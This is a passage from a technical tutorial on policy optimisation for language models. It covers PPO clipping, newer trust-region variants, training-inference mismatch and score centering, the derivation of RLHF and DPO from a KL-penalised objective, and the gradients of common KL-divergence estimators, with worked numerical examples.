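A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any state. The true gain is at least the estimated gain minus a penalty set by the state where the policy changed most. If the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, the new policy is certain to be better. Maximising the right-hand side at every update therefore produces a sequence of policies that never get worse. This guarantee assumes exact advantages, and the sequence may not reach the best policy.

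The penalty is too severe to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of just 0.001 at one state incurs a penalty of 39.6. TRPO, the practical algorithm, instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on the *average* KL divergence. This limit defines the trust region. The original proof does not cover a limit on the average, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that such a limit at least bounds how much worse the policy can become in one update.

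TRPO is awkward to run on large networks because it has to approximate the curvature of the KL constraint at every update. It also doesn't work with networks that have random noise, such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the critic.

### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the reliability of TRPO from ordinary gradient steps. They replaced the constraint with a change to the surrogate itself. For each sampled action, PPO maximises

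min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function returns a ratio unchanged if it lies between the two limits and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the value the paper suggests, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × A | Clipped ratio × A | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | remains |
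| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | remains |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | remains |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | remains |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

The gradient vanishes only when an action's probability has already changed by more than 20% in the direction that its advantage favours. With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.3, the objective stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1 and the same ratio, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other actions. The minimum is then the unclipped value, −1.3, and the gradient pushes the action's probability back down. Clipping without the minimum would give a constant −1.2, so the gradient would be zero and would not correct the increase.

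Clipping removes the gradient that would push the ratio further past the limits, but it doesn't keep the ratio within them. All actions share the same network weights, so updates for other actions can push one action's ratio well past 1.2. That action's clipped term then provides no gradient to bring the ratio back.

### The training loop

Each iteration of PPO has four stages:

1. Sample a batch with the current policy and store the probability of every sampled action.
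2. Score the results and use the critic to estimate advantages.
3. Go through the batch several times in small portions, called *minibatches*, and take one gradient step on each. One pass through the batch is an *epoch*.
4. Discard the batch and sample a new one with the updated policy.

In RLHF, the score in the second stage is the reward model's output minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. The full objective in the third stage has two extra terms:

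clipped objective − c₁ × (V(s) − target)² + c₂ × entropy

The squared error trains the critic to predict the return the policy later obtained. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across actions. In the example of repeated steps, it falls from 1.03 to 0.03 after ten steps. An entropy bonus makes the policy less likely to settle on one action too early. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ set the weights of these two terms.

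Schulman and colleagues also described a variant without clipping. It subtracts β times the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the updated policy, then adjusts β after each batch. β doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target and halves if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. This variant did worse than clipping in their tests. The KL penalty in RLHF is different because it measures divergence from the frozen reference model.

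Clipping does nothing if the developer takes only one gradient step per batch. The policy being updated is still the one that produced the samples, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of ratio × A is A × ∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient. The learning rate alone then determines how far the policy moves. With four steps per batch, the first is always an ordinary policy gradient step, and clipping can affect only the other three.

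### Ratios and probabilities in a large vocabulary

TRPO limits the change in the whole distribution over actions, while PPO uses only the ratio for the sampled action. The two are related through the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. This distance equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, so PPO checks one sample of a quantity whose average measures the change in the whole distribution.

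Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one sample is a poor guide when the vocabulary is as large as a language model's. They compare two changes:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | removes the gradient |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | keeps the gradient |

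The fall from 0.99 moves 19 times as much probability, yet only the rise from 0.0001 triggers clipping.

The limits also slow the growth of uncommon tokens' probabilities. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before PPO clips it. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require ε = 5, which would put no upper limit on the probability of a token that starts at 0.8.

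Unlikely tokens make up a significant part of what a model writes. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that PPO-style training clipped most often on mathematics problems. Many were numbers and symbols, and others were words that direct the reasoning, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since".

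Qi and colleagues then turned clipping off for tokens with a probability below 0.1 while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit made little difference, while removing only the lower limit made the reward rise quickly and then decline as the policy's outputs became less varied.

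### A bound for text of finite length

The TRPO bound breaks down for language models in its original form, because they usually train with γ = 1 and the penalty divides by (1 − γ)². Qi and colleagues derived two replacements for answers of at most T tokens:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 2 × R_max × T(T − 1) × D_max²

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 4 × R_max × D_sum

L′ is the surrogate gain, which multiplies each answer's reward by the sum of (ratio − 1) over its tokens and averages the results over answers. R_max is the largest absolute reward. D_max is the largest total variation distance at any token position, and D_sum is the sum of these distances over all positions, averaged over answers from the old policy.

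These bounds are of little use for updates of realistic size. L′ can never exceed 2 × R_max × D_sum, so the bound with D_sum can't guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the policy can get. The bound with D_max can guarantee an improvement only if D_max is below 1/(T − 1), which is about 0.001 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Both bounds support limiting changes in probability, but the size of the limit still has to be found by experiment.

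### DPPO and its rivals

Qi and colleagues' replacement for clipping, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but changes the test. It removes a token's gradient if the update would push the token further from the sampling policy and the distribution at that position has already changed by more than a threshold. Computing the full change over the vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore uses the sampled token alone:

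|new probability − old probability| > δ

A second version groups all the other tokens into a single outcome and uses the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the updated policy over the two remaining outcomes. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well gave similar results.

The researchers tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. The researchers traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, in which the probability of a token in a poorly scored answer fell by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilised training.

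In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. It is less clear that both halves of the argument against PPO explain this lead. Most of the runs with the simple probability test used δ = 0.2. A fall of more than 0.2 in probability is always a fall of more than 20%, so PPO would already have blocked every fall that this version of DPPO blocked. Even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 passes the test, although the KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, would stop it. The lead of the version with the simple test therefore can't come from stricter control of falling common tokens, and more likely comes from its looser treatment of rare tokens.

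Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a learned reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using a public reward model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model | Learned reward at step 150 | Learned reward at step 450 | Length-controlled win rate at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4% |
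| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% |

DPPO had a large lead in learned reward but a much smaller one in win rate. The researchers reported win rates at step 150 because later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval while their learned reward kept rising. A better limit on each update doesn't prevent this over-optimisation.

Yao and colleagues, a team that overlaps with DPPO's, replaced the hard cut-off with a gradual one in June 2026. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

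1 − |new probability − old probability| / δ

when the update moves the token further from the sampling policy. The weight shrinks as the token approaches the limit and turns negative beyond it, which pulls the token back. When the update moves the token closer to the sampling policy, the minus sign becomes a plus. DRPO matched or beat the alternatives in six settings. The same experiments give only partial support to the claim that a trust region is essential. Training without one did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three of the six, and in one of those it fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

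BandPO keeps the ratio but gives each token its own limits. These are the highest and lowest ratios the token could have without the whole distribution leaving a chosen trust region, so rare tokens get wide limits and common tokens get narrow ones. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over standard clipping on mathematics with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### When sampling and training software disagree

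So far we have assumed that the old probabilities are known exactly. In practice, developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same weights, a problem called the *training-inference mismatch*.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes several causes. The programs may store numbers at different precision, or one may contain a bug. They may also add the same numbers in a different order, which matters because computers round after each addition. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. Many systems also generate and train at the same time to keep their hardware busy, so some answers come from weights that are several updates old.

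Because of these differences, a ratio that uses the probabilities recorded by the sampling program differs from 1 before training has changed the model, so clipping can occur even with one step per batch. Many implementations avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program, but this removes the mismatch from the ratio without limiting the mismatch itself. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO from recorded to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew until training collapsed.

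Marek and Ryabinin explain why a small mismatch can do so much harm. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the training program gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the sampling program gives 0.62 and 0.38. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Yet the average update to the two logits is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, (0.02, −0.02), which moves the trained policy towards the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights, the same numerical error puts it ahead again, and the policy keeps following it. In general,

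average update = average reward × average ∇log π + covariance of reward and ∇log π

where the averages are over tokens from the sampler. The covariance carries the information about which tokens led to high rewards. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call *drift*, is zero when the two programs agree. Subtracting a group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, because an answer that has begun well has a positive expected advantage from that point on.

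This also explains why a model can safely learn by imitating text from a different model. The other model stays fixed, so training converges, whereas in reinforcement learning the source of the samples changes whenever the policy does.

### Weighting and clipping whole answers

The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each answer's gradient by the answer's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the sampler. This makes the average exactly right, but the weights can be very large. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the answer's weight is about 21,000.

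*Truncated importance sampling* applies a separate weight to each token and caps it, for example at 2. This controls the noise at the cost of some bias. CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, uses the same idea in place of PPO's clipping. Its gradient for a token is

clipped ratio × A × ∇log π

where the clipped ratio counts as a constant. With an advantage of 2, a ratio of 1.3 and a cap of 1.2, PPO's gradient is zero and CISPO's is 2.4 × ∇log π. Every token continues to contribute, including the rare ones that PPO tends to drop. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, with a cap on high ratios and no minimum above zero.

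The evidence on CISPO is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best asymptotic performance among recent methods, meaning the level that training approaches as compute grows. But Qi and colleagues saw it collapse in several of their runs. They suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens and so biases the update against those tokens.

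Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token-level ratios altogether. A ratio from a single sampled token adds noise without correcting the distribution, they argue, and since the reward applies to the whole answer, the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, uses

s = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1 / number of tokens)

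which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For ratios of 1.3, 0.9 and 1.0, s is 1.05. GSPO then keeps or drops the whole answer. Averages over long answers stay close to 1, so its limits are far narrower than PPO's, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above.

The Qwen team developed GSPO for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. In a 30-billion-parameter model, a single update changed about 10% of the subnetworks that handled a given answer, and token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO trained properly only when it recorded and reused the original choice of subnetworks, which GSPO did not need to do. GSPO also learned more than GRPO from the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate differences between sampling and training software too, but they report no test of this.

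The new weight probably doesn't explain GSPO's success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising because the clipping limits are so narrow that unclipped answers usually have weights within a fraction of a percent of 1.

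### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy removes the drift directly. The *score* of a token is ∇log π, and *score centering* subtracts its average under the sampler:

A × (∇log π(sampled token) − sum over tokens v of q(v) × ∇log π(v))

Here q is the sampler's distribution. In the two-token example, the subtracted term is (0.02, −0.02), so a constant reward no longer changes the policy. The correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler drew, so it avoids the extreme weights of importance sampling. Storing the full distribution for every token could take 20 terabytes per batch, so the researchers store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest. This adds less than 1% to the running time.

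They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with one gradient step per batch, storing the sampler's numbers at lower and lower precision. With 8-bit floating point, even the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably. When they also cut the sampler's stored context to 4 bits, the uncorrected version collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. They made the mismatch unusually severe so that differences would appear in short runs, and they assume that a milder mismatch does similar damage over longer runs.

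In a related test on a small model with artificial noise in the sampler's weights, DPPO collapsed at about step 160, 80 or 20, depending on the amount of noise. Truncated importance sampling did not collapse under the mildest noise, although Qi and colleagues had found that it made training less stable. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues took four gradient steps per batch, so much of the change in their ratios came from learning, which a trust region can restrain. Marek and Ryabinin took one step per batch, with a persistent numerical error that a trust region doesn't correct. Consistent with this explanation, PPO did not collapse in their tests when the sampler was up to 64 updates out of date, but it did when the sampler ran at low precision.

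Score centering has the opposite weakness. It removes drift, but it still evaluates each token by how the old policy would have finished the answer. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that score centering can fail when the policy moves far from the sampler, particularly in tasks where one action changes what the model sees next. They add a KL penalty between the trained policy and the sampler at each token, similar to the one in TRPO's original theory. Combined with truncated importance sampling, this method gave the best final results on all six of their agentic tasks. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it scored 14.3% higher than plain score centering.

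## How RLHF and DPO follow from one objective

Even with a limit on each update, thousands of updates can take the policy far from where it started. RLHF therefore subtracts the KL penalty from the expected reward. Both DPO and RLHF with PPO follow from the resulting objective.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

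Training maximises the average of J over prompts. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly J penalises moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.1, increasing the KL divergence by 1 raises J only if the expected reward rises by more than 0.1.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined this penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons of text. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it discourages the policy from concentrating on a few answers, as an entropy bonus would. It was also part of the task, because raters judged only the style of a story's continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

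A fixed β does not fix the distance travelled. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here e is the relative error, (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 and the measured KL is 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%.

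### The optimal policy

Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. We can then find the best one exactly. For a fixed prompt, writing out the KL divergence gives

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β × log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)))

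This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

Z = sum over y of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) with Z × π*(y) gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

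In the three-answer example, the starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 4. If the starting policy is also the reference, then at β = 1 the three terms are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.92. Dividing each term by their total, 14.50, gives the third row of this table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
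|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3.41 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 3.93 | 1.43 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy scores 3.41 − 0.74 = 2.67. Always answering C would score only 4 − 1.61 = 2.39, because it would raise the reward by 0.59 but the KL penalty by 0.87.

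Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. They point out that maximising reward alone collapses the model onto its highest-scoring outputs, as in the last row of the table. On their account, the penalty is part of the definition of the desired distribution, and reinforcement learning is one way to approximate it. DPO uses a different method to approximate the same distribution.

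### The normalising sum

For a real prompt, Z is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible answers of exactly 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Zeng and colleagues note that the same formula appears in models of how people choose between options, where calculating it exactly also requires a complete list of the options.

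Sampling from the reference model gives a usable estimate of Z only when π* is fairly close to the reference. Suppose A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001, and C's reward were 12. At β = 1, C would account for 78% of Z, yet about nine in ten batches of 1,000 samples would contain no C. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimated the optimum by reweighting samples from the reference model. The method required too much computation at larger KL divergences, where PPO continued to find higher rewards. Where they could make the estimate, PPO was well short of the optimum after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

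A policy gradient doesn't need Z. As Razin and colleagues derive, the gradient of the full objective is

∇J = average over y from π of [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))] × ∇log π(y)

Each sampled answer requires one score from the reward model and two log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference. The penalised reward in the square brackets also shows how training reaches the optimum. At β = 1 in the example, its values for A, B and C under π* are

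1 − log(0.094 / 0.5) = 2.67

2 − log(0.153 / 0.3) = 2.67

4 − log(0.753 / 0.2) = 2.67

Every answer has the same penalised reward, β × log Z, so no answer has a positive advantage and the average gradient is zero.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues use the constant β × log Z to explain some of PPO's instability. Without it as a baseline, the gradient can be noisy, and the critic PPO uses instead can be hard to train.

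### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The derivation of DPO runs the formula for the optimum backwards. Instead of starting with a reward and looking for the best policy, it starts with a policy and asks which reward would make that policy optimal. The first line is the optimum, with the prompt written out:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

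r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

This still contains the sum that nobody can compute. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Let w be the answer that a person chose and l the one they rejected. Both rewards contain the same β × log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(w beats l) = sigmoid(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

= sigmoid(β × log(π*(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β × log(π*(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)))

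The probability of a human choice now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the person made:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(π_θ(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β × log(π_θ(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with a different formula for the score. The score is now the answer's *implicit reward*, β × log(π_θ / π_ref), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began.

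In the example at β = 1, the optimal policy gives C an implicit reward of log(0.753 / 0.2) = 1.33 and B one of log(0.153 / 0.3) = −0.67. The gap is 2, the same as between their true rewards of 4 and 2, so C should win 88% of comparisons with B. At β = 2, the probabilities of C and B are 0.474 and 0.262, and their implicit rewards are 1.73 and −0.27. The gap is again 2, so the same human choices lead to different policies depending on β.

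The implicit rewards of A, B and C at β = 1 are −1.67, −0.67 and 1.33, which are the true rewards minus 2.67. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy, so this shift does not change it. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such rewards includes one member that a policy can represent in this way, the one for which Z equals 1.

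To train with DPO, a developer samples pairs of answers from the reference model, has people choose between them, and minimises the loss on those choices. If the comparisons came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, so that the reference is closer to the data.

### The DPO gradient beside the policy gradient

Differentiating the loss and reversing the sign gives the direction in which DPO moves the weights:

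β × sigmoid(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and DPO averages this expression over the comparisons in the dataset. The bracketed term makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The sigmoid weights each pair by one minus the predicted probability of the human choice, as the reward model's loss does. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

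At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a comparison in which C beat B then changes the three logits by (0, −0.5, 0.5). If RLOO sampled one B and one C from the same policy, their advantages would be −2 and 2, and the estimated gradient would be (0, −1, 1). Both methods move the logits in the same direction on this pair, but they get the pair from different sources and weight it differently.

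| | RLOO with a KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Samples from the current policy | Fixed dataset of comparisons |
| Weight on a pair | Half the gap in penalised reward | β × (1 − predicted probability of the human choice) |
| Networks needed | Policy, reference and reward model | Policy and reference |
| Use of human choices | Through the reward model's scores | Directly, in the loss |

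The policy gradient uses the human choices only through the reward model, so any error in the reward model carries over into the update. Under DPO, the comparison of C with B leaves A's logit unchanged. If the dataset contained no comparisons involving A, the loss would contain no information about whether A should become more or less likely. In a real network, A's probability would still change, because all answers share the same weights.

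At the optimum, RLOO's weight is zero for every pair because all the penalised rewards are equal, whereas DPO's weight is never zero for any comparison. DPO's updates cancel only on average, because people disagree. At β = 1, C wins 88% of comparisons with B, each with a weight of 0.12, and B wins the other 12%, each with a weight of 0.88. Frequency times weight is the same in both cases, so the opposing updates cancel.

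### Where PPO and GRPO put the penalty

The KL divergence over whole answers is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so a developer can charge the penalty token by token. PPO pipelines usually put it inside the reward:

reward for token t = −β × log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

Each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6 under the reference. If β is 0.1 and the reward model's score is 2, the token rewards are −0.07, 0 and 1.96. They add up to 1.89, which equals the penalised reward for the whole answer, 2 − 0.1 × log(0.18 / 0.06).

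When the penalty is part of the reward, it enters the advantage calculation. A token's advantage then includes the penalties on later tokens, so an early token that leads the policy into unfamiliar text shares the penalty for that text.

GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts a separate penalty term in the loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. However, it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation without dividing the penalty, which is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. In a group that splits 7 to 1 between right and wrong answers, the penalty therefore has a third of its nominal strength relative to the reward. More seriously, the training software differentiates the penalty term directly, which usually does not give the gradient of the KL divergence.

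### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Developers commonly choose from three estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post. Each uses only the probabilities of the sampled token:

k1 = log(π / π_ref)

k2 = ½ × (log(π / π_ref))²

k3 = π_ref / π − 1 + log(π / π_ref)

The averages of k1 and k3 over samples from the policy equal the KL divergence exactly, while the average of k2 only approximates it. The average of k3 is exact because the average of π_ref / π is 1. GRPO uses k3 because, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, it has lower variance than k1 and, unlike k1, is never negative.

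A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the error to the two ways in which the weights affect the average. They change the value of the estimate for each token, and they also change how often the policy samples that token. For k1 and k3, the full gradient is

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k × ∇log π

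Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because the software treats the samples as fixed, while putting it in the reward gives only the second.

For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.193, and its gradient is 0.222 on the first token's logit and -0.222 on the second's.

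| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| Correct | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

PPO usually puts k1 in the reward, which is correct. In the loss, k1 adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient, ∇log π, averages to zero. Although k2 is a less accurate estimate, it has the correct gradient in the loss, log(π / π_ref) × ∇log π. In the reward, k3 has the wrong sign in this example and pushes the policy further from the reference.

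GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, gives 0.300. Tang and Munos show that this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its two distributions swapped. Papers disagree about whether to call this version "forward" or "reverse". It still pulls the policy towards the reference, but combining it with the reward leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example at β = 1, λ is 4.28 and the probabilities are 0.15, 0.13 and 0.72 instead of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.75. The differences are larger for very bad answers, whose probability falls exponentially as the reward drops under the original objective but only in inverse proportion to λ − r(y) under the swapped one. GRPO with this penalty therefore does not optimise the objective that DPO follows from.

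Tang and Munos regard the swapped penalty as a bug. The term π_ref / π − 1 is in k3 only to reduce variance, and multiplying it by any constant would leave the average estimate unchanged. But doubling the term would double the penalty's average gradient, and removing it would make that gradient zero.

### Penalties that ignore later tokens

Even a correct gradient for each token can miss part of the gradient for the whole answer. An early token affects which text comes next, and so how far the policy later departs from the reference, but a penalty in the loss usually includes only each token's own log-ratio. Tang and Munos show that the full gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones.

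In the three-token answer above, the log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. The full gradient gives the tokens weights of 1.10, 0.41 and 0.41, while k2 in the loss gives them 0.69, 0 and 0.41. With k2 in the loss, the second token is therefore not penalized for leading to the third. A penalty in the reward can include these later penalties, because the advantage sums future rewards.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reduces the noise, by averaging over the possible next tokens at each position instead of relying on the one sampled. The paper derives an unbiased gradient to go with this estimate.

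### How much the gradient error matters

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with the correct gradient and with k3 in the loss. Both produced about the same reward for a given KL divergence. Tang and Munos suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference that swapping the two distributions made little difference. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. With the two models far apart, k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence. Gradients that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

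*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions, using RLOO to train Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

| Penalty | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
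| k3 in the loss | Swapped divergence | Stable |

Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave higher test accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the missing term, and these versions also outperformed k3 in the loss.

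The accuracy gains don't prove that the correct gradient gives higher accuracy at the same KL divergence. Shah and colleagues compared the methods at equal β, and accuracy rose as β fell. Since the two penalties have different strengths at the same β, k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Tang and Munos, who compared rewards at equal KL divergence, found little difference between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss. Both groups used verifiable rewards on mathematics, so neither tested the penalty with a reward model that becomes unreliable far from the reference, which is where the penalty matters most in RLHF.

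A penalty can also help when the samples come from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained on answers from policies up to 20 updates old. Using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, although neither gives an exactly correct gradient with old samples.

### Corrections to GRPO's penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight language model, identifies a second problem with using k3 in the loss. The gradient of k3 multiplies ∇log π by 1 − π_ref / π, which has no lower limit. If a token's probability is 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, the multiplier is −999, whereas the correct one is log(0.0001 / 0.1), or −6.9. A single rare token can therefore dominate an update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar instability in diffusion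 language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. The gradient spiked suddenly during training with k3, while training with k2 remained stable.

DeepSeek's correction multiplies k3 by the token's probability ratio:

(π / π_old) × k3

The ratio adjusts for samples from an older policy. It also depends on the weights, so differentiating it supplies the missing term. When the two policies are the same, the multiplier on ∇log π becomes

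k3 + (1 − π_ref / π) = log(π / π_ref)

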